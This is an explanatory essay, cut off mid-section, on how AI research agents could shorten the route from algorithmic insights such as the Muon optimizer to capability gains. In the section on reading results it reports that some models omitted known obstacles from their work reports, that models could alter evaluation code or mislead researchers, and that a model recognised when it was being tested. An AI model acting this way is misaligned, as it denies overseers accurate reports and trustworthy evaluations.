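# How automating AI research would change the path from insight to capability jump

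## Why do AI discoveries usually reach capabilities gradually?

Companies can make large AI models more capable by using more computing power (or "compute") for training, or by training them better. Training adjusts a neural network's billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the network predicts its training data well. Companies can improve training with cleaner data, a different network design or a different rule for adjusting the weights. Software progress is the growth in capability that comes from better methods and data while the hardware stays the same. An algorithmic insight contributes to software progress and is a new or modified method that gets more capability from the same compute.

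Human researchers have supplied most of these insights. Research agents, AI systems that write experiment code, run the experiments and analyse the results, now do part of that work, and AI companies want them to do much more of it. Whether agents would find more insights is a separate question from how soon an insight, once found, reaches a model that people use. At present that usually takes months and sometimes years.

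### What an insight is worth

Researchers can express the size of an insight as the increase in computing power that would have had the same effect. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls this a compute multiplier in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He writes that every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and once in a while a very large one of about 10x.

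Take a company that has set aside 10^26 arithmetic operations for its next training run, and suppose its researchers find a 4x multiplier. The company could now train the model it had planned for 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the budget. Or it could keep the run at its fixed size and get the model that the old method would have needed 4 × 10^26 operations to produce. That larger number is the run's *effective compute*:

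effective compute = physical training compute × all the compute multipliers found so far

If the same researchers had also found a 2x multiplier, effective compute would be 8 × 10^26, provided the two improvements don't overlap. According to Amodei, companies nearly always spend what they had planned and get a better model rather than a cheaper one.

A 4x multiplier raises capability less than it might seem, though. Amodei illustrates the usual relationship with a hypothetical $1 million model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model that solves 40%, and a $100 million model that solves 60%. Each tenfold increase in cost adds 20 percentage points, so a 4x multiplier adds about 12. Because capability rises by equal steps as compute multiplies, even a sudden discovery makes capability jump somewhat less abruptly.

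Nobody knows precisely how fast the multipliers accumulate. Amodei guessed about 4x per year. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, gives a best guess of about 10x per year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and suggests that better data may account for most of the growth.

### One idea's route to a released model

Most of the route from idea to product is hidden inside companies, but the optimizer Muon has an unusually complete public record. An optimizer is the rule that turns each batch of training data into adjustments to the weights. AdamW, which has long been the standard optimizer, scales the adjustment for each weight separately. Muon handles whole matrices of weights at once and evens out each update so that learning isn't concentrated in a few dominant directions.

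In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) reached the performance of GPT-2 (small), the smallest version of a 2019 OpenAI model, 1.35 times as fast as before. This first result was respectable, but the model was tiny, which left open whether Muon would help with models thousands of times larger.

Next came scale-up experiments, tests of one idea at successively larger sizes before a company uses it in its largest training run. A team at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, ran them. As Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, reported, Muon's advantage shrank as the models grew and the training lengthened. They traced this to two faults:

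- The weights kept growing during training until some values left the range that the chips' number format stores precisely. In an 800-million-parameter model the original Muon learned faster at first, so a short test would have shown only the good news. The cure was weight decay, a steady pull on every weight towards zero.
- The size of Muon's updates depended on the shape of the matrix. Large matrices changed too little, and small ones changed so much that training became unstable. The cure was to rescale each update by the square root of the matrix's longer side.

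With both fixes in place, Liu and colleagues used Muon to train models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and compared the results with those of a carefully tuned AdamW. Muon needed about 52% of the compute to get equal results, a multiplier of roughly 2x. The team then used Muon to train a 16-billion-parameter model.

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a new fault that appeared in a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model. Attention scores, the numbers that determine how strongly a model weighs each earlier piece of text, rose above 1,000. Scores that high usually cause sudden spikes in the training error and occasionally make the run collapse. The team's remedy was to monitor the scores during training and shrink the responsible weights whenever a score passed a set limit.

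Muon went into a frontier run only after this. A frontier run is at or near the largest scale a company can afford. It ties up a large block of chips, so it needs a place in the compute plan, which the company makes months ahead to divide its chips among projects. Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text) without any spikes in the error, and released the model in July 2025.

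Other companies still had to take the idea up. In June 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), described a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that its researchers had trained with Muon. The same month *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) still described optimizers of this type as having only "begun to take its place", AdamW's place. So the public record runs from a small test in 2024 to a second company's trillion-parameter model in mid-2026. (Some companies may have adopted Muon earlier without publishing the fact.)

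### The three delays

This history first shows *slow diffusion*. Publishing an idea is not enough to spread it between teams, between companies and into products. Moonshot published its results and code in February 2025, but other teams could not simply copy them. According to *Dion3* (2026), Moonshot's success depended on a lucky fit. Earlier versions of two standard software packages, PyTorch and Megatron-LM, happened to store the optimizer's data in a form that suited Muon, but later versions dropped that form. Kimi K2's design kept most of its matrices small, and Moonshot's way of dividing the work among chips also suited Muon. A team with a different design or newer software had to do more engineering before it saw any gain.

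*Scale-up experiments run at human pace*, which adds another delay. At each size, somebody has to design the test, wait for chips and then for the run, notice that something looks wrong, and work out why. Teams put up with this because small tests mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Muon was a good idea but still needed three fixes, at least one of which nobody had found necessary until the models got bigger.

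The remaining delay comes from *compute planning*. Leading companies own many more chips than they use for their best-known models, but the extra chips are already in use. Amodei writes that they go to research and development, and sometimes to larger models that are not ready yet or that needed more than one try. A team that proves its idea a week after a large training run starts will normally have to wait for the next one, however good the idea is.

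These delays spread a jump out as well as postponing it, because different models and companies pass through them at different times. Suppose a researcher finds a 10x multiplier. For some weeks the gain exists only in tiny models. Part of it disappears at the next size up until researchers fix the problem. The company puts a cautious version into a mid-sized model, then a fuller version into its next frontier run, and some months later a rival adds its own partial copy. Meanwhile, everyone keeps adding chips and finding ordinary 1.2x improvements, so capabilities have already risen by the time the full 10x arrives. Someone who looks only at released models sees several years of good progress instead of one jump.

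Some of the gradualness comes from scaling rather than waiting. Training models to reason at length by trial and error (reinforcement learning) became a focus of the field in 2024. Amodei described companies as starting with very small budgets, where going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and then working to scale up to hundreds of millions and billions. Much of the gain came from that scaling. Older ideas behaved similarly. Epoch AI discusses experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compare the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. The Transformer's multiplier was 6.3x at 10^15 operations and 26x at 3 × 10^16. Naively extending the trend to 10^23 gives more than 20,000x, but that is a long extrapolation from experiments that stopped at 10^18. If the pattern holds at all, a "2x multiplier" applies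 only at the scale where it was measured, and some ideas improve capabilities only as fast as companies buy chips.

### Delay, rate and step size

People who say automation would make discoveries "land faster" may mean several things, which a small calculation can distinguish. Suppose a company's researchers find multipliers that combine to 4x every year, evenly spread, and each takes twelve months to reach a released model.

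If agents cut only the delay, to three months, nine months' worth of finished insights reaches the company's models early. This is a one-off gain of about 2.8x, after which the company returns to 4x per year, nine months ahead of where it would have been.

If the delay instead stays at twelve months and agents help the company find twice as many insights of the same size each year, the extra insights have no visible effect for the first year. After that, software alone raises the effective compute of the company's models by 16x per year instead of 4x, for as long as the supply of insights lasts.

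The *size of each step* is another separate quantity. A 4x gain over a year can come from one 4x insight, two 2x insights, or seven or eight 1.2x insights.

In practice, delay and rate affect each other. Nobody could devise a fix for Muon's runaway attention scores until somebody had run Muon at a scale where the problem appeared. When one insight depends on the results of the previous test, shorter waits also mean more insights per year, so the gain is no longer a one-off.

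A "jump" in capabilities could be a discontinuity, meaning a gain far above the previous trend that arrives in one step, or an acceleration, meaning a steeper trend. If software progress runs at 4x per year, a 10x multiplier that reached a released model all at once would be a discontinuity, equal to about twenty months of progress. A company that went from 4x to 16x per year would also be 10x above its old trend after twenty months, but no single release would stand out from those around it. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. If the accelerating company releases a model every six months, each one brings a 4x gain instead of 2x, and the first may well look like a discontinuity.

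Most technologies improve without discontinuities. The forum essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, which also counts a sudden change in the growth *rate* as a discontinuity, offers a reason: most technologies combine many smaller innovations and work passably without some of them. Early guns were worse than crossbows, the arquebus was better in some respects and worse in others, and muskets and rifles followed. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because a chain reaction does not occur until every part is in place. The Muon optimizer followed the same gradual pattern as guns, since it worked in small models before anyone had fixed its problems. AI that improves AI might not follow that pattern. The researcher Paul Christiano expects a steeper trend, while the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a break in it.

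Much of the work of turning an idea into a released model is done by people, who read about the idea, code it, launch tests, work out what went wrong and decide who gets the chips. AI agents could do all of this faster, but the runs themselves would still need chips and time. Most of the delay might disappear, with discoveries quickly becoming capability gains, because large numbers of agents can pass on an idea, test it and replan around it without waiting for people. Or experiment compute, the computing power that companies spend on testing research ideas, might still set the pace, because a large test needs the same number of chips whether a person or an agent orders it.

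## Which steps can research agents take over, and how much time would that save?

At OpenAI, research agents now run for more hours than the researchers who direct them work. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of agent use among its research staff, reports that in mid-August agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, went from modest use at the start of the year to more than $600 of agent computing a day by mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay.

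How much sooner an idea reaches a released model depends on which steps agents do, and hours and dollars don't measure that. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's scheme, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. Since then agents have also taken on much more technical help and monitoring of runs, but high-level planning is still a very small share of their output.

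### Choosing ideas

People still choose most of the ideas. OpenAI writes that its staff set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The agents' output contains little planning, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent could change a team's direction with a one-sentence suggestion to drop a project, while the project's code takes thousands of lines.

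Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. An agent gets the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's own authors grade what it produces. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders know the problem better than any reviewer would. The team used this method because they thought existing evaluations were poor guides to open-ended research. Some set only narrow tasks with checkable answers, and others send AI-written papers to peer reviewers, who are overworked and inconsistent.

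They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

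These agents were given the question, but they failed to work out which explanations were worth testing and what evidence would settle the matter. This comes from only two papers, though, and researchers who have spent months on one answer may undervalue a different approach. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both released stronger models since July. The result is good evidence that an agent can have strong engineering skill without strong research judgement, but rather weak evidence about how long that gap will last.

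Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) offers an explanation for the gap. Lambert discusses autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that gives agents direct access to chips and a single target, such as lowering a model's prediction error on test data. Agents do well at this because every attempt gets a clear score. But people don't always find a model with lower error more useful, and a company has to improve many things at once without making others worse. Lambert thinks the best researchers "make many scalable ideas work *together*". He expects agents to level off at research because there are too many possible changes and the goal is too vague.

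Whether he is right depends largely on how much of research judgement can be scored. If a company could reliably grade whether an experiment was worth running, it could train agents on that grade, as it already trains them on whether their code works. But it often takes months to learn whether an idea works at scale, and even then it is hard to tell which of many decisions deserves the credit.

### Writing the code

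Automation is furthest along in coding. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Models can also complete longer tasks than before. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, about the longest METR could measure with its existing tasks.

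An agent that writes 80% of the code saves less than 80% of the coding time, because someone still has to specify what the code should do and check that it does it. Anthropic found that human review increasingly became the constraint as Claude produced more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Errors in research code can be especially hard to notice. An ordinary program often crashes or draws complaints from users when it goes wrong, but a mistake in a training program may only make the model slightly worse than it should have been. The team may then drop a good idea because its test used faulty code. Writing code quickly without checking it can therefore cause delays later.

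### Launching and repairing runs

A training run on many chips can stop because of a wrong setting, a full disk, a failed chip, or incompatible software packages. Researchers have traditionally lost days to these problems. OpenAI says, based on colleagues' reports, that agents are very good at fixing them. Attendance at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding sessions. Fewer people also post in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI doesn't think those questions have moved to another human-run channel.

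In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company started tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of agents, but OpenAI is cautious about the cause because its computing power also grew a lot over the same period, and people with more chips run more experiments even without agents.

Tests outside the companies' daily work support the same conclusion. In CORE-Bench, a model receives a published paper's code and data and has to reproduce the reported results. Anthropic writes that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Rerunning a paper's experiments is easier than running a new one, because the correct answer is known and the code has worked before. But much of the labour in scale-up experiments is of this kind.

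Agents probably save the most calendar time at this step, even where they save little labour. If a run crashes at midnight and nobody looks until morning, the test is delayed nine hours for a repair that may take ten minutes. An agent that watches the run can make the repair at once, and the time saved accumulates over a chain of twenty or thirty tests.

### Reading results

An agent can plot the results of an experiment, compare it with earlier runs and write a summary within minutes. It can also try to find out why an experiment failed. In one of the tests OpenAI uses to judge whether its models can help improve AI, the model gets the code and logs from failed research experiments at the company and has to work out what went wrong. This is similar to what Moonshot's researchers did when Muon caused trouble in larger models.

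An experiment that looks like a success is a harder case. In the 800-million-parameter test, Muon learned faster at first while the weights were growing out of control. Nobody would have labelled those logs "failed" before giving them to an agent. Someone had to be suspicious of a good result, and it is difficult to test whether an agent would be using a collection of known failures.

Reliable reporting is another problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that both new models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Such an agent, testing something like Muon, might report the faster learning and leave out the growing weights.

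OpenAI also describes worse possibilities in the card. A model could change evaluation code or results, or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, and such contributions "may look like ordinary work". OpenAI is preparing for this threat and doesn't claim that it has happened. The risk still gives researchers a reason to keep checking agents' work, which takes time. An agent's summary of an important experiment saves no time if a researcher has to rerun the experiment before trusting it.

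### Deciding what to scale

At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Putting an unsound idea into a frontier run can spoil the whole run.

OpenAI's next goal would change the earlier steps more than this one. The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI says people would supervise that system, partly for safety reasons. It writes that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself without people, and that it will slow or stop development if it can't safeguard its systems. So people may keep this decision even after agents could make it well.

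A few people can make the decision in an afternoon if the evidence is clear. Gathering enough evidence to make the case takes weeks, and agents can help with much of that work.

### How much of the research do agents lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though still under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is too high if those models tend to overrate what models contribute. But the rise is probably too large for rating errors to explain entirely.

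The index measures the share of the work that Claude leads, which may differ a lot from the share of time saved. It could overstate the time saved if Claude leads thousands of useful side experiments while every release still depends on a few decisions by people. It could also understate it, because Claude speeds up many tasks that it doesn't lead.

OpenAI chose a milestone instead of a percentage. According to The Information, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that he expected an automated research intern by September 2026. On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had one, by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would occupy a skilled person for several days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had already told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human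 intern for most tasks. (He works for the company that sells it, but he also knows what its interns do.)

The qualifiers "well-defined" and "under human direction" matter a lot in that definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to measure how often agents succeeded at researchers' requests, and estimated each task's difficulty by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An intervention may be a single sentence of correction, in which case the researcher still saves most of a day. But somebody has to be there to give it, so an agent that needs help at eleven at night waits until morning.

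OpenAI's success rate also excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain, because computing the rate requires knowing which tasks succeeded. Most open-ended research falls into that group. Kirgis and colleagues built their test around this kind of work.

A third measure is how models perform in tests. OpenAI rates how far a model could speed up AI development under its *Preparedness Framework*, which it uses to track dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the level OpenAI calls High, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In November, according to the newer card as quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to outside users. GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach it.

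OpenAI used five tests for this rating:

- finding the cause of failed research experiments;
- writing a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing program does;
- cutting the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy;
- improving an already trained model within a fixed budget of time and computing power;
- training a model on data from machine-learning competitions, where OpenAI compares the result with reference solutions.

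The small-model test is close to the one Muon passed in 2024, and Mowshowitz calls the new model's score on it a huge jump. So agents may soon produce many promising results at the first stage of the route, though Muon's record shows how much work can follow that stage.

Each of these tests has a score or a known answer, and Lambert expected agents to do well at that kind of work. He singled out PostTrainBench (OpenAI used a "Lite" version) and predicted that progress on it would soon become distorted. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in this sort of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in getting it without making the model worse in other areas. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which makes any test score harder to trust. Mowshowitz doesn't think the tests give a good picture by themselves, but finds them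 useful alongside experience from using the model inside the company.

### What the saved time is worth

Suppose agents do get much better at the steps that people now do. The effect on the whole route follows from Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl's work on parallel computers inspired. The law gives the speed-up of a whole process when only one part of it becomes faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

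Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If the old process takes 1 unit of time, the new one takes 1 − *p* for the unchanged part plus *p*/*s* for the faster part, so the speed-up is 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). As *s* grows, *p*/*s* approaches zero and the speed-up approaches a limit of 1/(1 − *p*), however good the agents are.

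As an illustration with invented numbers, an idea might take 40 weeks to go from a notebook to a released model. People work for 18 of those weeks, and for the other 22 everyone is waiting for runs to finish. So *p* is 18/40, or 0.45.

If agents make all the human work ten times faster, the 18 weeks shrink to 1.8 and the route takes 23.8 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.7x. If the human work takes no time, the route still takes 22 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.8x. Speeding up the human work more than tenfold would therefore save at most another 1.8 weeks.

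Late-2026 agents don't make all the human work ten times faster. The next table splits the 18 weeks among the steps and assumes a speed-up for each. Both sets of numbers are guesses, chosen to fit the evidence on where agents are strong and weak.

| Step | Weeks of human work | Assumed speed-up | Weeks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and designing the idea | 3 | none | 3 |
| Writing code | 5 | 10x | 0.5 |
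| Launching and repairing runs | 4 | 10x | 0.4 |
| Reading results | 4 | 2x | 2 |
| Deciding what to scale | 2 | none | 2 |
| Total | 18 | about 2.3x | 7.9 |

The route now takes 29.9 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.3x. Choosing, reading and deciding take 7 of the 7.9 weeks of human work that remain. OpenAI expects this pattern, in which the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. In this example, further improvement in coding would barely shorten the delay, whereas an agent that read results as well as a good researcher would save up to two more weeks.

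The same calculation works for Anthropic's 26%, though it stretches what that figure measures. If Claude led 26% of the human work in every step, and that work then took no time, the 18 weeks of human work would fall to about 13.3 and the whole route would be 1.13x faster. The real effect could well be larger, because this leaves out the help Claude gives with the rest of the work.

### Many ideas at once

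The 40-week example follows a single idea. A company has hundreds in progress, and its researchers work on other ideas while they wait for a run. The number of ideas a company finishes each year can therefore rise much more than the time per idea falls.

With the same invented numbers, a researcher who always has another idea ready and spends 18 weeks of work on each gets through about 2.9 ideas a year. If the work were ten times faster, that would rise to about 29. Each idea would still take 23.8 weeks to reach a model, so output would grow tenfold but the delay would fall by only 40%. With the more modest speed-ups in the table, output would grow about 2.3x and the delay would fall by a quarter.

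The shorter delay brings only a one-off gain, about 1.5x if software improves 4x a year and each idea arrives 16 weeks earlier. Having more good ideas per year would raise the rate of progress.

Ten times as many ideas would probably yield fewer than ten times as many good ones, because researchers tend to try their most promising ideas first. Lambert also expects more repetition and waste as companies add agents and computing power to a problem. A researcher who tests ten times as many ideas needs about twelve runs in progress at any moment instead of about 1.2, which takes ten times the experiment compute unless the tests are smaller.

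The 22 weeks of machine time include repeat runs after mistakes, tests that ran one after another because nobody was free to set them up together, and runs that continued for days after they were clearly hopeless. Agents could cut all of these. They could also write faster code for the chips, which the second of OpenAI's tests measures, and the final training run might become shorter too.

Suppose 6 of the 22 weeks went to repeated runs that better code and closer monitoring would have prevented. Without them, and with human work ten times faster, the route would take 17.8 weeks, a speed-up of about 2.2x instead of 1.7x. But if the extra ideas all have to wait for the same chips, adding 8 weeks to the original 22, the route would take 31.8 weeks and the speed-up would drop to about 1.3x.

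## Would ideas still spread slowly between teams and companies?

An idea that works for one team has to reach the company's other teams before it can improve the company's best model. To improve other companies' models, it also has to spread outside the company. Agents could speed up both kinds of spread, but probably by very different amounts.

### Inside one company

To use a new idea, other teams have to notice it, reproduce it in their own code and combine it with their other changes. When people do this, routine delays take up a lot of the time. For example, a researcher hears about a result at a meeting, finishes a current project before trying it, and then has to adapt code that a colleague wrote for a different model. People often don't write up failed experiments, so another team may repeat them.

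Agents that share one store of code, logs and results could remove most of this waiting. Suppose an agent finds on Monday that a new method cuts the cost of training by a sixth. It saves the exact code, settings and logs, including those from failed attempts. Agents on other teams search the store whenever they start a task, so on Tuesday an agent working on a coding model finds the method, adapts it and reruns the test overnight. By Thursday the company knows which of its projects benefit. People might have needed a month or two. Agents already reproduce published experiments well, which is similar work, but there is little public evidence on how fast ideas move within AI companies.

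Some of the work would be harder to reduce, because improvements interfere with each other. Two changes that each give a 2x multiplier may give only 2.5x together if both fix the same weakness, such as unstable training. Nobody can test every combination, since 20 candidate changes have about a million. A company can keep one shared recipe and add changes one at a time, but then it only knows how each change performs with the recipe it was added to. Muon, for example, did well at Moonshot partly because Kimi K2's design kept most matrices small. If agents improve the recipe every week instead of every few months, results go out of date sooner and teams have to retest more often.

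Faster sharing would also spread doubtful results faster. Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 50 really help, with a test that detects 80% of the good ideas and wrongly passes 5% of the useless ones. It passes 40 good ideas and about 48 useless ones, so more than half of the apparent successes are false. Repeating the test on those 88 ideas adds only 9% more testing and leaves 32 good ones and two or three useless ones. Repetition removes most lucky passes, but it doesn't fix a fault in the test itself, such as a run too short to reveal that weights grow under Muon. Agents that all run on the same model may also overlook the same things.

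The number of candidate improvements could also slow their spread. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cautions that this is not eight times as much research. Still, people have far more to read if they want to know what their colleagues have changed. An agent can read all of it and still not know which twenty of several hundred small gains deserve a larger test.

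My best guess is that automating AI research would let a clear result in familiar code spread in days instead of weeks, but would help much less with a small gain that depends on the rest of the system.

### Between companies

Rivals can learn about an idea from a publication, from a researcher who gossips or changes employer, or by working backwards from a released model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses two cases of working backwards. With limited public information, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. And after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies followed within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI suggests that a breakthrough may spread quickly partly because it proves that something is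 possible, which leads others to put real effort into it.

A company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would still need to train a new model, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI assumes, for the sake of argument, that this training run would take three months. In practice, companies that copy others also have to pay for research to find out what works. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

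Followers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice loosely called distillation. This copies abilities without revealing the methods behind them. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that distillation could make a follower's compute go several times further. It works less well as models get smaller. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, while models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters trained on its answers scored 62.1% and 33.8%.

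### What the open-weight lag measures

The most common measure of how far followers trail is the gap between closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

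To get this number, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, an open-weight model counts as caught up even if its score is slightly lower. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

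The lag also depends on the subject. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

All these figures measure how fast capabilities spread, which is only loosely related to how fast ideas spread. A follower can catch up by distillation without learning the leader's methods, or know the methods and stay behind for lack of chips. The comparison also provides little evidence about how ideas pass between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all keep their best models closed. Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low: open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers aim more at the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models.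 So four months is probably closer to a lower bound on the capability gap than to a measure of how long an algorithmic insight stays secret.

### Secrecy

Companies have good reasons to slow the spread of their ideas to competitors. In autumn 2026, METR used internal data and interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR found it hard even to describe some of the cuts without revealing what had been removed.

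Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR worries about. Anthropic was also preparing to sell its shares to the public that month, so the commercial reason alone might explain much of the decision. The cuts are still decent evidence that Anthropic thinks part of its lead consists of knowledge that others could use, though they don't prove that rivals would have gained much.

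METR itself did not see everything. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes from its report, about 15 staff interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic held back data in a few cases.

Agents could make secrets easier to keep because, unlike researchers, they don't change jobs and take what they know with them. If a few people direct thousands of agents, fewer people would also know each method in detail. But the shared store that lets ideas cross a company in days would hold every experiment, including the failures, so anyone who stole it would get years of research at once.

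### Between the laboratory and the public

A company can use a model for research as soon as training ends, long before customers can use it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, and staff were already using the most capable one. Safety tests, pricing and a lack of spare computing capacity may delay a release by months, but the company can still use the model to develop its successor in the meantime. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, adds that AI companies run their models on vastly more computing power than outsiders do, so they would benefit more even if everybody had the same model.

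Holding a model back also slows the spread of ideas between companies, because rivals can't study its behaviour or train on its answers. It doesn't slow the company that built the model, so ideas can spread very quickly within the leading company while reaching its rivals very slowly.

### How a steady lag can hide a growing lead

Suppose a follower gets all of a leader's insights six months late. If the leader's software progress is 4x a year, the delay puts the follower behind by a factor of 2 in effective compute. If agents raise the leader's pace to 16x a year, the same delay puts the follower behind by a factor of 4, even though the lead measured in months hasn't changed.

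| Follower's delay | Leader's advantage at 4x a year | Leader's advantage at 16x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4x | 2x |
| 6 months | 2x | 4x |
| 9 months | 2.8x | 8x |

To keep the leader's advantage at 2x, the follower would have to cut its delay from six months to three. Epoch AI's illustrative training run would take all three months, leaving no time to find out what the leader did. If greater secrecy stretched the delay to nine months, the advantage would be 8x. Any difference in chips multiplies the advantage, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute and a six-month delay would go from 20x behind to 40x behind.

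The leader may also benefit from the spread of ideas. Epoch AI points out that companies with a lot of compute can copy those with little, especially if the smaller companies publish their models. A leader that publishes little but reads everything its rivals publish can add their ideas to its own. Epoch AI also expects leading companies to be able to run more of the best AI systems on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

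An industry average would hide much of this. Suppose there are ten equally good companies, and one of them adopts an insight each month from January to October that adds 20 points to its model's score. The average rises by a steady two points a month, even though the first company is 20 points ahead of most of its rivals through May.

### Followers have agents too

The argument for a growing lead depends on followers copying no faster than they do now, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Agents do best when they have a clear target and a score, and reproducing a known result gives them both. A follower's problem is easier than the open questions that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to answer, because the leader has already shown that an answer exists and roughly how good it is. Agents could try hundreds of guesses about how the leader did it and keep the ones that come closest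 to the leader's result. So they might help with copying sooner than with inventing.

Followers may not need the leader's secret models to reproduce its discoveries quickly. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August 2026 that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A company that can download a capable research agent can run as many copies as its chips allow. Academics took seven months to rebuild most of AlphaFold 2. If research agents cut that kind of work to two months, a leader's advantage from each discovery would be much shorter.

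But testing the hundreds of guesses takes experiment compute, and followers have less of it. Followers also need clues about what to try, and some insights leave far more than others. Anyone who used o1 could see that it reasoned at length before it answered, which told rivals where to look. A better optimizer or a cleaner set of training data may leave no visible trace except a model that is somewhat better for its cost, and outsiders usually don't know the cost. Agents would probably help rivals work out the more visible insights much sooner, but they would help much less with the hidden ones. If Epoch AI is right that better data may account for most software progress, a large part of a leader's advantage comes from hidden insights.

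## Could automated researchers skip the scale-up experiments?

Companies run scale-up experiments because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a larger one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example. Beam is a language model with 501 billion parameters, of which it uses about 23 billion for each token. The company tried every change to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, on models with roughly 300 million to 6 billion parameters. It moved proposed changes up to the next size in bundles.

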